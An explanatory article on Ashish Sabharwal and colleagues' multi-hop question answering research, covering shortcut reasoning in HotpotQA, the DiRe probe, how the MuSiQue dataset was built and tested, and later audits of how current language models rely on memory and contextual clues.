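# Ashish Sabharwal's work on multi-hop question answering: MuSiQue and IRCoT

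## How models answer multi-hop questions without taking the steps

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that require linking two or more facts. For example, to answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", someone who does not know the answer has to find out who the first President was (Sam Nujoma) and then who succeeded him (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Each step is a hop, and the single-hop question it answers is a sub-question. Sam Nujoma is the bridge entity, the answer to one sub-question that the next sub-question mentions. His name does not appear in the original question, so the first step looks unavoidable.

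Researchers pose such questions in two settings. In the reading comprehension setting, the model gets the question and a fixed set of paragraphs. A few are supporting paragraphs, which contain the facts needed to answer the question. The others are distractor paragraphs, which look relevant but are not needed. In the open-domain setting, the model gets only the question and must first find the evidence in a large collection of text such as Wikipedia. Researchers usually score both with answer F1, which measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

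Ashish Sabharwal, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, has worked on both settings with his institute colleague Tushar Khot and with Harsh Trivedi and Niranjan Balasubramanian of Stony Brook University. In *MuSiQue* (2021), the four aimed to build multi-hop questions that a model cannot answer by skipping steps, because models could score well on the datasets of the time while linking few facts. In *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (IRCoT, 2022), they addressed such questions in the open-domain setting with a model that searches while it reasons. Trivedi is the first author of both papers.

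### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

Most of the evidence for that discovery comes from one dataset, *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which has about 113,000 questions written by crowd workers. Yang, Qi and colleagues showed each worker the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, one of which linked to the other article, and asked for a question that needed both. Their example is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", with Thom Yorke as the bridge entity. A smaller share of the questions compare two things, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. In the reading comprehension version, the model receives the two original paragraphs shuffled with eight distractors found by a keyword search on the question.

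The HotpotQA team knew that some workers wrote questions that needed only one paragraph to answer. They moved about 18,000 mostly single-hop questions into the training data. They also checked a sample of the development set by hand and judged 92% of it to be multi-hop.

One question in the dataset is about the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. A model is meant to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut and then look up his novel. But Trivedi and colleagues point out in the MuSiQue paper that the paragraphs supplied with the question mention only one person who is famous for a satirical novel. A model can find that person and copy the title without learning who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A shortcut is any such way of reaching the right answer without the intended steps.

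In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested how well a model could do with shortcuts of this kind. They had BERT, a language model then in wide use, read and score each paragraph separately and answer from the highest-scoring one, so it could not combine information from different paragraphs. It scored 67 F1 on HotpotQA, while the best system in their comparison scored just under 70. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and still scored 82 F1 after the researchers removed one of the two supporting paragraphs.

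The same team checked 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed multi-hop reasoning. In 35 cases the distractors were too weak. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was meant to protect, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal (the bonobo, formerly the pygmy chimpanzee). Another asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, and only one actress in the paragraphs held a government position. Another 26 questions contained conditions that a reader could ignore, 8 were not multi-hop, and the other 4 had faulty answers.

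Much of the gap between 92% and 27% probably comes from what each team examined. The bonobo question has two parts when read alone, but whether a reader needs both depends on the other paragraphs supplied with it, which Min and colleagues took into account. Their figure also covers only bridge questions. On comparison questions that require both paragraphs, their one-paragraph model did little better than chance.

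Models can also use word overlap to find an answer without taking the steps. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, had a model score every sentence separately and pick the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57% of HotpotQA questions, against 5% for a random choice. One of their examples asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader should go from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence about Delhi already shares "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" with the question. Finding the right sentence is easier than producing the answer, so 57% is a generous estimate of how many questions such a model could answer.

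Harder distractors make this shortcut less effective, but much of the effect disappears once a model trains on them. For each question, Min and colleagues chose the eight distractor paragraphs that their one-paragraph model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell from 67 to 47 F1, then rose to 60 after they retrained it on paragraphs chosen the same way. In the open-domain setting it scored only about 38 F1, largely because the search missed paragraphs it needed. A keyword search on the bonobo question, for example, does not find the bonobo paragraph, because the question never uses the word. IRCoT tries to address this search problem.

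### Removing the supporting facts in parts

The success of a model that cannot link paragraphs shows that shortcuts exist, but not how much an ordinary model, which reads all ten paragraphs together, relies on them. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), which has the same four authors as the later papers, proposed a way to estimate this reliance for any model.

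They started from the minimal requirement that good multi-hop reasoning must use one supporting fact to select or interpret another. They called a failure to do so disconnected reasoning (DiRe). Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War began. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other says that India became independent in 1947. A model that reasons properly uses the year from the first fact to choose the second. A model taking a shortcut finds the only sentence about a country gaining independence and answers "India", regardless of when the Cold War began. If the model must also give the supporting facts, it can separately find the only sentence that mentions the Cold War and return both sentences.

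The test for this works as follows.

1. Delete the Cold War fact from the context, leave everything else in place, and put the question to the model. Record its answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that fact, delete the one about India, and put the question again.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers came with the higher confidence.
4. Compare that answer with the correct one.

Neither run contains both facts, so the model cannot have linked the two sentences in the text. If step 3 still selects "India", the model has met the condition for disconnected reasoning on this question. The authors call step 3 a trivial combination because it only picks the more confident answer. When the task is to name the supporting facts, the trivial combination pools the two lists.

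Two supporting facts can be divided in only one way. With more facts, the procedure has to cover every division into two non-empty parts. For n facts there are 2^(n-1) - 1 of these splits, which makes 3 for three facts and 7 for four. (Each fact can go to either side, which gives 2^n arrangements. Half are duplicates with the sides swapped, and one of the rest leaves a side empty.) The probe needs every split because a model may link some facts and not others. Suppose a model properly connects the first two facts of a three-hop question and then guesses the third step independently. Separating the first two facts breaks the model's reasoning, so the probe can detect the guess only with the split that keeps them together. The probe therefore takes the model's best result over all splits, and success on any one of them counts as disconnected reasoning.

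The researchers use this method for two measurements that are easy to confuse. The first concerns a given model. They train the model on HotpotQA in the usual way, run it on the probe, and give each question the lower of its ordinary score and its probe score. If answers are scored by exact match, a question counts as disconnected only if the model gets it right both normally and under the probe. They credit the rest of the ordinary score to combining facts. Since a model may fail the probe merely because it has never seen a context with part missing, they repeated the measurement after training the model on 1% and 5% of the probe data, and the results hardly changed.

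The other measurement is a dataset's DiRe score, which is the score a strong model can get on it by disconnected reasoning alone. To measure this, they train a strong model on the probe itself, so that it learns whatever disconnected tricks the data allow. On HotpotQA, the score was 59.8 F1 for answers and 91.2 for naming the two supporting paragraphs. The second result is striking because researchers had treated that task as a check on whether models reasoned properly.

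Individual models combined facts less than their leaderboard scores suggested. XLNet, a large language model from 2019, scored 71.9 answer F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points came from combining facts. A much simpler recurrent network, reimplemented from the baseline in the original HotpotQA paper, scored 60.2 and got about the same number of points from combining facts. Nearly all of XLNet's twelve-point lead therefore came from disconnected reasoning. On a stricter measure, which requires the right supporting paragraphs as well as the right answer, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points, only 3 of which came from combining facts. To check the probe, Sabharwal and his coauthors built a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. It scored almost the same on the probe as on HotpotQA, as it should if the probe works.

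### What the probe cannot show

XLNet is now an old model, and the probe is less reliable for models that have learned more facts in training. Suppose a model learned in training that the Cold War began in 1947. If that fact is missing from the context, the model can still supply the year, match it to India, and answer by the intended steps. The probe will still count the answer as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the probe would be unfair to such a model.

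Later results are hard to interpret for this reason. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave the HotpotQA probe to Llama-2-13B, an open language model that they had not trained on the dataset. It scored 44.2 F1 with a supporting paragraph missing, compared with 68.7 on the original questions. They concluded that the model uses the same shortcuts as earlier models. Perhaps it does, but it could also have got these scores by answering from memory.

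Current models seem to rely heavily on memory. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on three 2026 models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max). They took 300 HotpotQA questions and, among those that a model answered correctly, counted how often removing the evidence for one hop made it fail. This share, which they call the Behavioral Necessity Rate, averaged 16.6%. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text made no difference to accuracy. Each question rests on two articles, and the rate averages over both. So even if every failure came from removing the evidence that states the answer, the models still answered correctly about two times in three without it. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions or will appear elsewhere in the text, but many are probably recalled. Tao and colleagues note that their rate measures whether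 an answer survives the removal, not what the model did internally.

A model can pass the probe and still reason badly, because the probe only catches models that answer without combining the facts. For example, a model would pass if it matched the two sentences because both contain "1947", without using the fact that the question is about independence. Bhuiya and colleagues argue that tests which expose shortcuts have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a model that fails has a problem, but a model that passes may still have one that the test doesn't detect. In their experiments, an older attack that adds paragraphs with wording similar to the question did not hurt Llama-2-13B, which scored 51.7 F1 with the added paragraphs and 50.3 without. When the added paragraphs instead formed a complete and plausible chain to a wrong answer, it lost 12 points. GPT-4 lost 14 under the hardest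 version of this attack.

The 2020 paper also partly repairs existing datasets. For each two-fact question, Trivedi and colleagues made three versions of the context, one with both supporting facts and two with one of them missing. The model must label each version as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, and its answer counts only if all three labels are right. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to fail this test. When the Cold War fact is removed, it uses a sentence about another war that began in 1950 and labels the text sufficient, even though the years no longer match. A model that connects facts has an advantage even if it has memorized a few of them.

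This change lowered HotpotQA's DiRe score from 59.8 to 40.7. To check that the drop was not just due to having to get three things right at once, Sabharwal and his coauthors scored three harmless variants of each question together, which barely lowered XLNet's results. They also checked 115 questions and found only 2 where a randomly chosen distractor could replace the missing fact. Still, disconnected reasoning could score 40.7 points, and the questions were the ones HotpotQA's crowd workers had written, including the one about Vonnegut's satirical novel.

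## How MuSiQue builds questions that need every step

Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue around a calculation of when a model is more likely to succeed by taking a shortcut than by working through every step. Suppose a model gets any one step right with probability p when it has the answers to the earlier steps. If success on each step is independent of the others, the model gets all k steps of a k-hop question right with probability at most p^k. It can instead skip to the last step and guess from the remaining clues. The probability that this works, r, is no higher than p, but it doesn't depend on the number of earlier steps.

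If p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, a model that takes both steps of a two-hop question succeeds 64% of the time, slightly more often than one that guesses, which succeeds 60% of the time. With three hops, the success rate of taking every step drops to 51%, and with four to 41%, while the rate for guessing stays the same. Adding hops to make questions harder therefore also makes the shortcut more rewarding by comparison, and a model trained on such questions will tend to learn it. Assuming that the steps are independent probably exaggerates the effect. If a model that gets one step right is also more likely to get the next one right, its success rate falls more slowly than p^k.

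Since p depends mostly on the model, someone building a dataset has to lower r, in this example to below 0.41 for four-hop questions. Min and colleagues had tried harder distractors without changing the questions. In an early version of the MuSiQue paper, Trivedi and colleagues argued that this cannot work for some questions. One of their examples asks for the city across the Charles River in Massachusetts where Facebook began. The reader should find out that Facebook began at Harvard and then that Harvard is in Cambridge, but the mention of the river is enough to identify Cambridge. Wikipedia may contain no good distractor for a question this specific. Trivedi and colleagues therefore decided to assemble multi-hop questions from a very large supply of single-hop ones and discard the combinations that a model could guess.

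### The MuSiQue condition

To decide which combinations to throw out, they needed a test. They represent a multi-hop question as a graph. Each sub-question qᵢ is a node with answer aᵢ, and an arrow runs from qⱼ to qᵢ if qᵢ mentions the answer to qⱼ. Let M be a strong question-answering model, C the paragraphs supplied with the question, and ∅ an empty context. The question meets the MuSiQue condition if both of these hold:

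- M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked, C) ≠ aᵢ for every arrow from qⱼ to qᵢ
- M(qᵢ, ∅) ≠ aᵢ for every sub-question qᵢ

The model must fail to answer each sub-question that mentions an earlier answer when that answer is blanked out, even with all the paragraphs available. It must also fail to answer each complete sub-question when it has no paragraphs.

One MuSiQue question is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" *CONRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) traces its chain from Billy Giles to Belfast, then to Northern Ireland, then to the pound sterling. The masked version of the last sub-question asks for the currency of an unnamed place. If the paragraphs mentioned only one currency, a model could still answer it, and the question would fail the condition.

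The masking test covers every arrow because a model can also skip a step in the middle. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.8, but can guess the second answer of a three-hop question 70% of the time without the first. If it guesses the second answer and then does the last step, it succeeds 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), compared with 51% (0.8³) if it takes all three steps. The no-context test is meant to catch answers from memory.

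Whether a question meets the condition depends on the model M. Trivedi and colleagues filtered questions with models from around 2020, and a model that knows more facts or spots subtler clues could answer sub-questions that those models failed. Most current language models can probably say which country Belfast is in without reading anything. So meeting the condition shows that a particular model could not skip a step, but it is much weaker evidence about later models.

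### From single-hop questions to connected pairs

The construction has eight steps, and the first three produce pairs of single-hop questions that satisfy a version of the condition.

Trivedi and colleagues started with questions from five existing datasets based on Wikipedia: SQuAD, Natural Questions, MLQA, T-REx and Zero Shot RE. Each question came with an answer and a supporting paragraph. They had to clean this material first, because errors multiply when questions are combined. If 20% of single-hop questions are faulty, about half of all three-hop questions built from them will contain at least one fault (1 - 0.8³ = 0.49). There were too many questions to check by hand, so the researchers trained five models and dropped a question if none of the models' answers shared a word with the reference answer. They also dropped questions whose answer did not appear in the paragraph. Finally,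 they removed paragraphs shorter than 20 words, which made the questions too easy, and those longer than 300, which would have made the final contexts too long for the models of the time.

In the second step, the researchers looked for pairs of questions that share a named entity, such as Belfast, as a bridge. The two questions had to come from different paragraphs, and the final answer could not appear in the first question. Because two mentions of "Cambridge" may refer to different cities, the researchers also required three automatic checks to agree: a tagger had to assign both mentions the same entity type, a Wikipedia search had to return the same top result for both, and a model that links names to Wikipedia articles had to choose the same article for both.

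In the third step, which they call disconnection filtering, they applied the condition using Longformer-Large, a language model built for long texts. They divided the questions into five parts and trained two copies of the model for each part, so that every question got two predictions from models that had not trained on it.

For the first question of a pair, the models saw the question without any paragraph, and the researchers kept it if the models' average answer F1 was below 50. For the second question, the researchers masked the bridge entity and supplied the supporting paragraph with nine distractors, found by a keyword search on the masked question. They kept the question if the average answer F1 was 25 or less, or up to 75 if at least one model failed to identify the supporting paragraph perfectly, presumably because a good answer without the right paragraph may be luck. As with the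 DiRe score, the researchers trained the models on these incomplete questions.

Trivedi and colleagues chose these cut-offs by judgement, after reading a sample of predictions at different scores to see where an answer began to mean the same as the correct one. For example, "President Barack Obama" scores 80 F1 against "Barack Obama", though both name the same man. Lower cut-offs would have left fewer guessable questions but also a smaller dataset.

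The filter is also looser than the written condition because the researchers ran the no-context test only on the first question of each pair. They did this partly for simplicity and partly because masking already removes some of the second questions. In a longer chain, a middle question is the second of one pair and the first of the next, so it has to pass both tests, and only the final question skips the no-context test. A model that has found that Billy Giles died in Northern Ireland may therefore be able to name the currency without using the paragraph that gives it.

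Trivedi and colleagues reported in the early version of the paper that they began with about 2 million single-hop questions and kept 760,000 after cleaning. These formed 12 million possible pairs, of which 3.2 million passed the filter.

### From pairs to a dataset

Two surviving pairs that share a question make a three-hop question. In the fourth step, Trivedi and colleagues built questions of two to four hops in six shapes. Three of the shapes are simple chains, one for each length. In the other three, a sub-question needs two earlier answers that do not depend on each other. In an example from Bänziger and colleagues, the question is when the first "establishment that McDonaldization is named after" opened in the country where Horndean is. The reader must get from McDonaldization to McDonald's and, separately, from Horndean to England before looking up when the first McDonald's opened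 in England (1974). Here the filter masks one entity at a time, so the date must be hard to find when either "McDonald's" or "England" is masked.

Long chains of questions are hard to turn into one readable sentence, so the researchers limited each single-hop question to 10 tokens (roughly, words) and the total to 15 or 20, depending on the number of hops. To keep the dataset varied, they used each bridge entity in at most 25 multi-hop questions and each single-hop question in at most 100. They also removed any question that formed part of a longer one.

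The fifth step divides the questions into training, development and test sets. If the division were random, a sub-question from the training set could reappear in the test set inside a different multi-hop question, and a model could recall its answer. Trivedi and colleagues therefore counted two multi-hop questions as overlapping if they shared a sub-question, an answer to any sub-question or a supporting paragraph. They searched for a training set that overlapped as little as possible with the other two sets, then deleted any overlap that remained. If the Billy Giles question is in the test set, no training question should have Belfast as the answer to any of its steps. They also kept overlap between the development and test sets low, but did not eliminate it.

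The separation is nearly complete. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses MuSiQue as one of its tasks, excludes 22 training questions, about one in a thousand, because they match a development question or one of its sub-questions. A larger leak can come from the five source datasets. In the notes accompanying the data, Trivedi and colleagues warn that sub-questions from the development and test sets may occur in the training sets of those datasets, and they list the affected questions so that others can leave them out. Leaving them out is easy when training a small model on SQuAD, but much harder when using a large language model already trained on web text that may well include these public datasets.

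In the sixth step, each question gets a context of 20 paragraphs, consisting of its supporting paragraphs and distractors. To find distractors, the researchers joined the sub-questions into one search query, leaving out the intermediate answers. For the Billy Giles question, the query would mention his death and a currency but neither Belfast nor Northern Ireland. This search should return paragraphs about other deaths and other currencies, which could lead a model that skips a step to a wrong answer.

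MuSiQue also takes all its distractors from paragraphs that answer some other single-hop question in the cleaned collection, so a distractor for one question can be a supporting paragraph for another. In HotpotQA, by contrast, the distractors come from Wikipedia at large, while the supporting paragraphs are ones that its builders chose to base questions on. A model may learn to tell the two apart without reading the question.

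People enter the process only at the seventh step, where they turn the single-hop questions into one natural question. Trivedi and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do this. An older dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, also joins facts but relies on a limited set of hand-written rules, which they say makes it easy for large language models. A hundred people tried 20 examples each, and the researchers chose 17 of those people to write the whole dataset. These workers saw the sub-questions, the paragraphs and the links between them. They first checked that each pair of linked mentions referred to the same thing, and the researchers discarded the question if any pair did not. The workers confirmed the links 92% of the time, so the automatic matching in step two had worked well.

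The workers then wrote a question that used the information from every sub-question and had the same answer as the last one. Unlike HotpotQA's workers, they only had to phrase a question whose steps were already fixed. The instructions encouraged short wording and implicit inferences. The Billy Giles question, for example, never mentions a country, so the reader has to realise that the currency depends on which country Belfast is in. The researchers read samples from each worker after each of nine batches and sent corrections where needed. The work cost about $11,000 in all.

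The result of these seven steps is MuSiQue-Ans, in which every question has an answer in its context. Trivedi and colleagues report these sizes:

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14,376 | 4,387 | 1,175 | 19,938 |
| Development | 1,252 | 760 | 405 | 2,417 |
| Test | 1,271 | 763 | 425 | 2,459 |
| All | 16,899 | 5,910 | 2,005 | 24,814 |

Four-hop questions make up 17% of the development and test sets but only 6% of the training set, so models train on relatively few of the longest chains.

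The eighth step adds an unanswerable twin for each question. The researchers pick one sub-question at random and build a new context that never mentions its answer. If they pick the sub-question about where Billy Giles died, no paragraph in the twin mentions Belfast, though one can still cover Northern Ireland's currency. A model that skips to the last step may still answer "pound sterling" when it should report that the text is insufficient. As in the group's 2020 repair of HotpotQA, an answer counts only if the model also judges correctly which contexts are sufficient.

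The 2020 method relied on annotators to mark the supporting facts, and annotators can overlook a paragraph that contains the same fact. For MuSiQue, the researchers know the answer to every sub-question, so they can exclude every paragraph that mentions it. The questions and their twins together form MuSiQue-Full, which has 49,628 items, twice as many as MuSiQue-Ans.

### What the design costs

Trivedi and colleagues' filter kept 74.5% of the first questions they tested but only 26.5% of the second ones. A model could often answer the second question with its key entity missing, which helps explain why questions written without such a check have so many shortcuts. The final dataset uses 21,020 different single-hop questions, a small part of the original collection. It has only 4,132 different final answers, so each is the answer to about six multi-hop questions on average.

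The filtering also removes some kinds of questions more than others. A detailed question, such as the one about the city across the Charles River, is likely to fail the masking test, while a bare one about a country's currency or a restaurant's opening date is likely to pass. The matching rule also requires every intermediate answer to be a named entity that the next question mentions, which excludes comparison questions like HotpotQA's and any question that requires counting. Most questions in the dataset are simple chains. Bänziger and colleagues found that 2,066 of the 2,417 development questions (85%) have no branches.

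The filter also ran on pairs of questions, before anyone had written the final question or chosen its 20 paragraphs. A worker's wording could add a clue that the masked sub-question lacked, and the new context could contain fewer plausible wrong answers than the nine distractors in the test. The construction makes shortcuts less likely but doesn't guarantee that any particular question is free of them.

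Composed questions can also read unnaturally. The McDonald's question contains the phrase "in the country Horndean is located", and someone who wanted to know when McDonald's came to England would be unlikely to mention Horndean or a sociological term. Some of this comes from hurried wording, but some comes from the aim of requiring every step. People who ask real questions usually include whatever details they have, and extra details can let a model skip a step. For *MoNaCo* (2025), a later dataset of questions that can take dozens of documents to answer, crowd workers first write questions that would interest a particular kind of person, without templates, and annotators then break the questions into steps. This produces more realistic questions, but the builders can no longer choose each step for how hard it is to guess.

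## Testing whether MuSiQue resists shortcuts

To test how well the construction had worked, Trivedi and colleagues trained three models that could not reason properly and measured their scores. A question-only model was given no paragraphs, so it had to guess or recall the answer. A context-only model was given the paragraphs but not the question. A one-paragraph model, like the one Min and colleagues built for HotpotQA, picked a single paragraph and answered from it. Every question in these datasets is supposed to need at least two paragraphs, so any points these models score come from shortcuts.

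The researchers did the same for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, using 20,000 training questions from each to match the size of MuSiQue's training set. They also trained models that saw everything, and computed each dataset's DiRe score, the score that a strong model can get by disconnected reasoning alone. For comparison with people, they had the same crowd workers answer 125 questions from each dataset. The answer F1 scores were:

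| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue-Ans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best unrestricted model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| One paragraph only | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Context only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The one-paragraph model scored about half as high on MuSiQue as on the other two datasets. It scored even lower (28.0) when the researchers cut MuSiQue's contexts from 20 paragraphs to 10, the number in the other datasets, so context length doesn't explain the gap. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model that never saw the question got 50.1 F1. HotpotQA's DiRe score is higher than the 59.8 that the same group reported in 2020, probably because they used a stronger model this time.

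Some of MuSiQue's advantage comes from how the researchers filtered it. They removed questions that Longformer-Large could guess, then used Longformer-Large again for the one-paragraph model and the DiRe score. They checked whether the filter had made MuSiQue hard only for transformers, the family of networks to which Longformer belongs. A recurrent network scored 13.6 on MuSiQue and just over 50 on each of the other datasets, so the difficulty wasn't limited to transformers. But a more capable model might still find shortcuts that Longformer missed.

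People beat the best model by 28 points on MuSiQue, compared with 10 on HotpotQA and 3 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The best model on MuSiQue splits the question into sub-questions and answers them one at a time. It scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. These scores are close to those predicted by the calculation behind MuSiQue, in which a model that takes every step and gets each one right 76% of the time should succeed on 58%, 44% and 33% of the questions.

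A model that read the whole context at once and answered directly scored about 42 at every question length. A model that guesses from the last step would show the same flat pattern, but so might one that reasons properly if the steps in longer questions were easier. On four-hop questions, the direct model beat the step-by-step model by about 14 points. The step-by-step model struggled partly because it split questions badly. When the researchers gave it the correct sub-questions, it gained 9.4 points overall but still scored well below people.

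### Which parts of the construction matter

Trivedi and colleagues then rebuilt the dataset with one part of the construction missing each time, and retrained the models. These are the answer F1 scores:

| | One paragraph only | Context only | Whole context and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue-Ans | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the disconnection filter | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| With a random data split | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |
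| With distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |

Without the filter, the one-paragraph model did almost as well as the model that read everything. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a language model wrote the questions for the combinations that the filter had removed. Its wording may have contained more clues than a crowd worker's would. Still, a 27-point rise is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

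The random split had an even larger effect, because MuSiQue uses some single-hop questions in dozens of multi-hop ones. With that split, a model could score 69.5 without seeing the question, presumably by recognising paragraphs from training and repeating their answers. Building questions from shared parts creates this problem, so the method depends on the careful split.

Taking distractors from paragraphs that answer other single-hop questions lowered the one-paragraph model's score by about 10 points. The effect was greater on the task of identifying the supporting paragraphs, where the context-only model scored 66.4 F1 with distractors from all of Wikipedia, close to its 67.6 on HotpotQA, but zero with MuSiQue's own distractors.

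The unanswerable twins in MuSiQue-Full reduced the restricted models' scores to nearly zero. On the test set, the one-paragraph model fell from 35.7 to 2.3. The scoring is stricter because a model must also judge which context is sufficient, which it can rarely do from one paragraph. Stricter scoring alone doesn't explain the drop, though, since the best unrestricted model on the test set kept two thirds of its score, falling from 52.3 to 34.8. The labels are also mostly sound. One of the researchers judged 50 contexts by hand and agreed with the label on 45.

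### How much disconnected reasoning remains

Trivedi and colleagues also reran the filter on the finished validation questions, using models trained on the final training set. Of the sub-questions that mention an earlier answer, 79.0% passed, compared with 26.5% in the original filtering. About a fifth failed because a model could answer them well enough with the earlier answer masked. The share of whole questions with at least one such weak link between sub-questions could be higher, because a four-hop question has at least three links.

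The DiRe scores also look less favourable for MuSiQue as a share of what models score normally. Trivedi and colleagues based them on a model that selects paragraphs and then answers. On MuSiQue, this model scored 47.3 normally and 37.8 by disconnected reasoning, which is 80% as much. The share was also 80% on 2WikiMultihopQA (63.4 against 79.5), and it was 92% on HotpotQA. The researchers do not report these ratios, which are only indicative. They trained the model separately for the DiRe score, so the questions it got right by disconnected reasoning need not be among those it got right normally. The probe also takes the best result over every way of dividing the supporting facts, which gives it more chances on longer questions.

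Shortcuts earned far fewer points on MuSiQue than on 2WikiMultihopQA, but they did not clearly account for a smaller share of the points that models scored at the time. MuSiQue's main advantage was its larger gap between the human score and the DiRe score, which was 40 points, compared with 20 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 16 on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could not easily have explained a model's score of 70 on MuSiQue in 2022.

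### Removing one paragraph at a time

Models now score well above that level, but they also store much more knowledge from training. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models questions from several datasets without any context. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave exactly the reference answer to 27% of the MuSiQue questions, 35% of those from 2WikiMultihopQA and 41% of those from HotpotQA. The other eight models scored between 7% and 17% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue was the hardest to answer without context, but GPT-4o still did far better than the question-only model of 2022, which scored 4.6 on the more lenient F1 measure.

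In September 2026, Tao and colleagues tested how much this matters when models do have the paragraphs. Their REALHOP audit covers 790 MuSiQue questions and uses the same three 2026 models as their HotpotQA test. Each model answered first with the full context, then once per hop with that hop's supporting paragraph removed. Another language model compared the answers with the reference answers and accepted paraphrases.

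The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) is the share of these removals that make a model fail, counting only questions it answered correctly before any removal and weighting each question equally. For example, one three-hop question asks what currency is used where Billy Giles died. If a model fails without the paragraph on Giles's death but still answers "pound sterling" when either of the other two paragraphs is removed instead, the question scores one third.

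With the full context, the models answered 87.4% of the questions correctly on average. With one supporting paragraph missing, they answered 65.4% correctly. As a control, Tao and colleagues removed a similar amount of text that was not evidence, and accuracy was 87.3%, so the loss of evidence caused the drop. The BNR was 27.4% for MuSiQue, compared with 17.0% for 2WikiMultihopQA and 16.6% for HotpotQA.

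MuSiQue therefore still resists shortcuts better than the older datasets, though the comparison is rough. Tao and colleagues removed whole paragraphs from MuSiQue but only the supporting sentences from the other two, which should raise MuSiQue's rate. Its longer chains should lower the rate, because a model that skips to the last step will be unaffected by more of the removals.

A model that used only the last supporting paragraph and remembered no facts would fail exactly one removal per question, which is half of them for two hops, a third for three and a quarter for four. The audit has 430, 244 and 116 questions of these lengths, so the model's BNR would be about 41%. The measured rate is lower, so even if the tested models skipped every earlier step, they must often have got the answer without the paragraph meant to supply it, either from memory or from elsewhere in the context.

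As with the DiRe probe, however, a model that answers correctly after a fact is removed may have connected the facts as intended and taken the missing one from memory. A low BNR shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the paragraphs, but it doesn't establish whether the model skipped a step.

### Memory and clues in the context

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 questions to make each paragraph necessary. They replaced the people, places and things in each chain with invented ones and wrote the new facts into the supporting paragraphs. They also added competing paths that lead to a wrong answer. In their example, the question is about a manuscript by Evan Hale's son, on display at Harbor Museum. The context also mentions a manuscript by Hale's nephew, on display at West Museum, so a model that only looks for a manuscript in a museum will find two.

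The BNR rose to 94.4%, while the three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. About two thirds of their wrong answers were the ends of competing paths. Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, checked 100 of the rebuilt questions and found errors in 2.

The researchers added the changes in stages to a smaller set of 73 questions to see which ones mattered. They also ran six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but measured only their accuracy.

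| | BNR, 2026 models | Accuracy, 2026 models | Accuracy, older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 23.3% | 94.9% | 65.5% |
| Invented entities | 57.9% | 93.0% | 58.8% |
| Invented entities and competing paths | 91.3% | 82.8% | 19.5% |

Invented entities raised the BNR by 35 points and competing paths by another 33. The experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of memory and clues in the context, so these similar increases don't show that the two matter about equally. The first stage also changed how the evidence was worded, splitting some facts across two sentences. More importantly, it left the original distractors in place, and these are about real people and places. The few sentences about invented ones may stand out, which would make the answer easier to find without every step. The competing paths then add wrong answers that may be stronger than those in the original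 contexts. The second increase therefore shows how models behave when a good alternative is present, not how often they used clues in MuSiQue itself.

The 2026 models lost only 2 points of accuracy when they could no longer recall the answers, so they did not need memory to do well. When competing paths were added too, they still answered 83% of the questions correctly, and they usually failed when a paragraph was missing. They can evidently link facts when a question requires it. The low BNR on the original questions therefore mostly reflects a weakness of MuSiQue as a test of current models, and is less informative about what those models can do. The older models did much worse once competing paths were present, which suggests that they relied more on clues.

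The audit also has limits. Tao and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, and the rebuilt questions have planned chains and invented names, unlike most questions people ask. Removing a paragraph from a rebuilt context can also remove part of a competing path.

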